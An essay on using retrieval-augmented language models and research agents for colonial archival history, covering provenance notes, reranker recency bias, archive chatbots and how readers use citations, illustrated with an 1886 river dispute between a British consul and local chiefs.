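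**A developer can reserve places in the search results for each period.** Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann divided their thirty years into equal periods and took the same number of passages from each. With six periods and 20 passages per period, the historian gets 120 passages, and a period with many records can't crowd out one with few. A developer could also reserve places for officials, missionaries, traders and colonised writers, though the researchers didn't test that. Some of the reserved passages will be irrelevant. They should still appear in the search results, but the answer doesn't have to use them.

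**Keep provenance attached to every passage.** Cutting up a document can separate a claim from the name of the person who made it. If "The Consul reports" is in one passage and three pages of his complaints are in the next, the model may read the complaints as the government's own findings. Berman and colleagues cite earlier research in which adding authors' names to retrieved documents improved models' citations. For the river dispute, each passage could begin with a note like this:

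> Writer: British consul, who wanted a gunboat. Based on: an unnamed trader's report. Written: West African coast, 1886. This copy: government reprint, 1887. Transcribed by: software, checked by a person.

The note should also identify the edition. In one session, ChatGPT offered Waddington a link to what it called a scholarly resource, but the file was a neo-Nazi edition of *Der Giftpilz* with a tribute to its publisher.

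The last line of the note matters because software can create new archival silences. Sanjurjo found that the model reading the Havana registers rarely invented anything. It typically erred by skipping something, such as a note in the margin, a second offence or the line recording a prisoner's death. The project therefore has each page read twice, separately, and records confidence for each field. It also distinguishes what a reader saw on the page, such as a prisoner's age, from what somebody inferred, such as his motive.

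**Grouping copies before choosing passages can keep a repeated claim from crowding out other accounts.** Suppose the model reads only the ten highest-ranked passages. The chiefs' petition ranks 14th, below nine retellings of the consul's claim, so the model never sees it. If the system first combines the nine retellings into one entry, the petition moves up to sixth. The entry can include the number of copies, so the model still has that information without reading the claim nine times.

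**A model that finds no account should say where and how it searched.** "No account by the chiefs exists" is a much stronger claim than "I found none". A better answer than either would be "I searched the consular files and two Lagos newspapers, in English only, and found no account by the chiefs." A reader can then see that the model didn't search the mission archives or search in Yoruba. If a catalogue lists a petition that has since gone missing, the model should mention the entry.

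A model that uses retrieval can still make things up. Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann cite research in which commercial legal tools with retrieval gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. The tools may have improved since, but someone should still check that each retrieved passage supports the claim attached to it.

### When the ranking favours newer text

Many systems use a second model, called a reranker, to order the retrieved passages by relevance. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, tested whether dates affect that order. They had a model rank 100 passages for each of a set of ordinary search questions. They then put a false publication date in front of every passage, giving the top passage 1926, the next 1927 and so on, with 2025 for the last, and had the model rank them again.

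All seven models moved passages with newer dates up the ranking. The average date in the top ten shifted later by 0.8 to 4.8 years, depending on the model and the set of questions, and one passage moved 95 places. Larger models were generally less affected.

Neighbouring passages were one year apart, so even the worst model only replaced its top ten with passages from about five places further down, on average. The effect is modest, but it could easily push out a document that had only just made the list. Preferring newer text is sensible for a question about this year's tax rules, but for a question about 1886 it favours the website of the 2000s over both the consul's dispatch and the chiefs' petition.

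A reranker that favors later dates would also favor modern historians, who are often more reliable than the dispatch. But a user who wants to know whose account it is needs the document in which the account began. The simplest precaution is to hide the dates from the reranker and restore them before the model writes its answer. Ordinary code can use the dates to reserve places in the results for each period. The developer should also check that the date field doesn't contain the year the scan was uploaded.

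Models may also have trouble reading old documents. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026), a paper on questions about legislation, cites research in which models were much more accurate on modern legal cases than on nineteenth-century ones.

### Archive assistants and "instant history"

Some archives now offer a chatbot that searches their documents and writes an answer. Finn and Khosrowi argue in *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’* that these assistants blur the line between finding records and writing history. The European Parliament's assistant, for example, invites people to type a search, but its suggested questions include "What was the Maastricht Treaty?" Answering that properly involves choosing sources, asking who wrote them and comparing them with other research. A user who sees only the finished paragraph may not realise that the answer required these steps.

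The Parliament's publicity made the confusion worse by promising that the archives would "speak directly to citizens". According to a description that Finn and Khosrowi cite, the assistant could search only 75,000 checked files, 5% of the 1.5 million, and used at most ten documents for each answer. Yet one person commenting on the launch was delighted to get history that was "not intermediated" and "not filtered".

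This could be a serious problem for colonial history. The Lisbon archive that holds Portugal's colonial papers is among the institutions planning or testing an assistant. Nobody had scanned its Mozambique papers when Błoch and colleagues described the collection, so an assistant asked about Mozambique might answer confidently from whatever else was available.

Finn and Khosrowi recommend that archives describe the source base prominently, separate searching from interpretation, and call the result a "document synthesis" instead of an "answer". The first two suggestions are the most useful; a new label probably won't change much. Finn and Khosrowi's evidence that people misunderstand these tools comes largely from a few online comments.

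Kim-Baumann and Hiltmann's software separates finding passages from interpreting them. A historian searches in one tab, accepts or rejects the passages, and has to move the accepted ones to another tab before a model will interpret them. In the first tab, a model also scores each passage against criteria the historian wrote, and must justify the score with evidence from the text. These scores correlated only weakly (0.275) with the system's original similarity scores, so this check changes what the historian sees. Historians will probably accept the extra work, but most public chatbot users won't. A public chatbot could at least list the documents above its summary.

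### Agents that do archival research

The most capable models can now work as agents, which plan a task, search, read the results and try again without waiting for a person. In *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, Humphries (2026) describes asking one to identify the maker of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook of a journey from Montreal to Fort William, a fur-trade post on Lake Superior. Humphries had spent many hours on the problem without success, but GPT-6.2 Astra identified the artist in 22 minutes. It also found a reference to a little-known diary in a paper archive and correctly predicted that the diary would confirm its answer.

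The curator Abe Zettek and a colleague, Shawn Patterson, had identified the artist, Chabot, two years earlier for a museum exhibit, although Humphries had thought it unlikely that a person could have done so. Humphries (2026) reports this in a later post, *The Implications of Fast History*, and adds that the pair had never put their findings online. The model's result is more convincing because the two investigations reached the same answer independently.

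This is good evidence against a general claim that AI can only repeat popular sources. Working out who made a record is also the first step in source criticism. Clifford got similar help with the Colonial Office Lists, yearly directories of British colonial officials. He had worked on them for almost a year and was struggling to trace officials from one colony to another. Claude Fable suggested using the short biographies at the back, which he had never noticed. Those biographies could help an auditor identify the roles of many authors, but the Colonial Office published no similar directory of the people its officials governed.

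It is harder to infer from the sketchbook case that agents can weigh a consul's account against a chief's, because the question of who drew the sketchbook had one right answer, which a diary could confirm. Breen (2026), in *AI labs need to start funding historical research*, argues that models do best on problems that experts have already identified, where the evidence is digitised and somebody can clearly prove or disprove the solution. Often nobody can clearly prove or disprove that the chiefs had good cause, and the petition that might help may exist only on paper.

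Agents also make Finn and Khosrowi's concern more pressing, because an agent can find the records, interpret them and hand over a finished argument. Its user should therefore ask for a log of what it searched, opened and rejected. For provenance, *The Agents Are Waking Up*, an earlier post on Humphries's blog, suggests telling an agent to go through digitised microfilm and save the relevant documents with their archival citations as filenames.

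### Whether readers notice

Attribution helps only if people read it. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, watched 12 students use nine AI systems. The students had to judge whether answers were accurate, which gave them a good reason to look at the sources, but they clicked on only about 12% of ChatGPT's references and hovered over about 22%, and no system did better. They still reported high satisfaction, mostly above 4 out of 5. The sample is very small, and some students may have read a source's name without clicking or hovering, but people who aren't asked to judge accuracy would probably check even less.

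Citations can also make readers trust an answer more than they should. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, showed people answers with zero, one or five citations. Citations increased trust even when the researchers had chosen them at random. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less, although this may be partly because suspicious people are more likely to check. A footnote to the 1930s textbook could therefore make "the chiefs closed the river without cause" more believable without showing that the claim came from the consul.

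The name of whoever made a disputed claim should therefore be in the sentence. Further details can go behind a link:

| Where it appears | What it should contain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| In the sentence | Whose claim it is, if the claim is disputed | "The consul reported that the chiefs had no cause." |
| On hovering or tapping | Date, the writer's interest and the number of copies | "Dispatch of 1886. The writer wanted a gunboat. Nine later copies found." |
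| After a click | The passage itself, and the source it repeats | The textbook sentence, then the reprint, then the dispatch |
| Beside the answer | What the system searched and didn't find | "English-language sources only. No mission archives." |

*Attribution Gradients* (2025) tested a design much like the third row, in which readers open a citation step by step and can follow an excerpt's own citations back to earlier evidence. In a lab study, people who used it wrote much better corrections to AI-generated claims than people who used a tool for chatting with papers, with about the same effort. They also retained evidence they had come across. The participants were revising claims about research papers, so casual readers may not open the citations. But the design suits colonial history well, because a reader could trace the consul's claim from the textbook back to his dispatch.

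Attribution becomes clutter when it interrupts undisputed facts or repeats what a link could hold. An invented example is "According to the consul's dispatch of 1886, as reprinted in 1887, the chiefs closed the river, which trading firms' ledgers also report, without cause, according to the consul." A clearer version is "The chiefs closed the river in 1886. The consul reported that they had no cause, but the chiefs wrote that traders owed them duties." This version cites each party once, where their accounts differ.

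Clicks are a poor way to judge which design works, since a reader who got the consul's name from the sentence has no need to click. A better test would be to show one group of readers the name in the sentence and another group the name in a footnote. A few minutes later, the researcher would hide the answer and ask who had claimed that the chiefs closed the river without cause. Each reader should also answer a question about an undisputed fact, such as whether the river was closed, because too much attribution might make them doubt that too.
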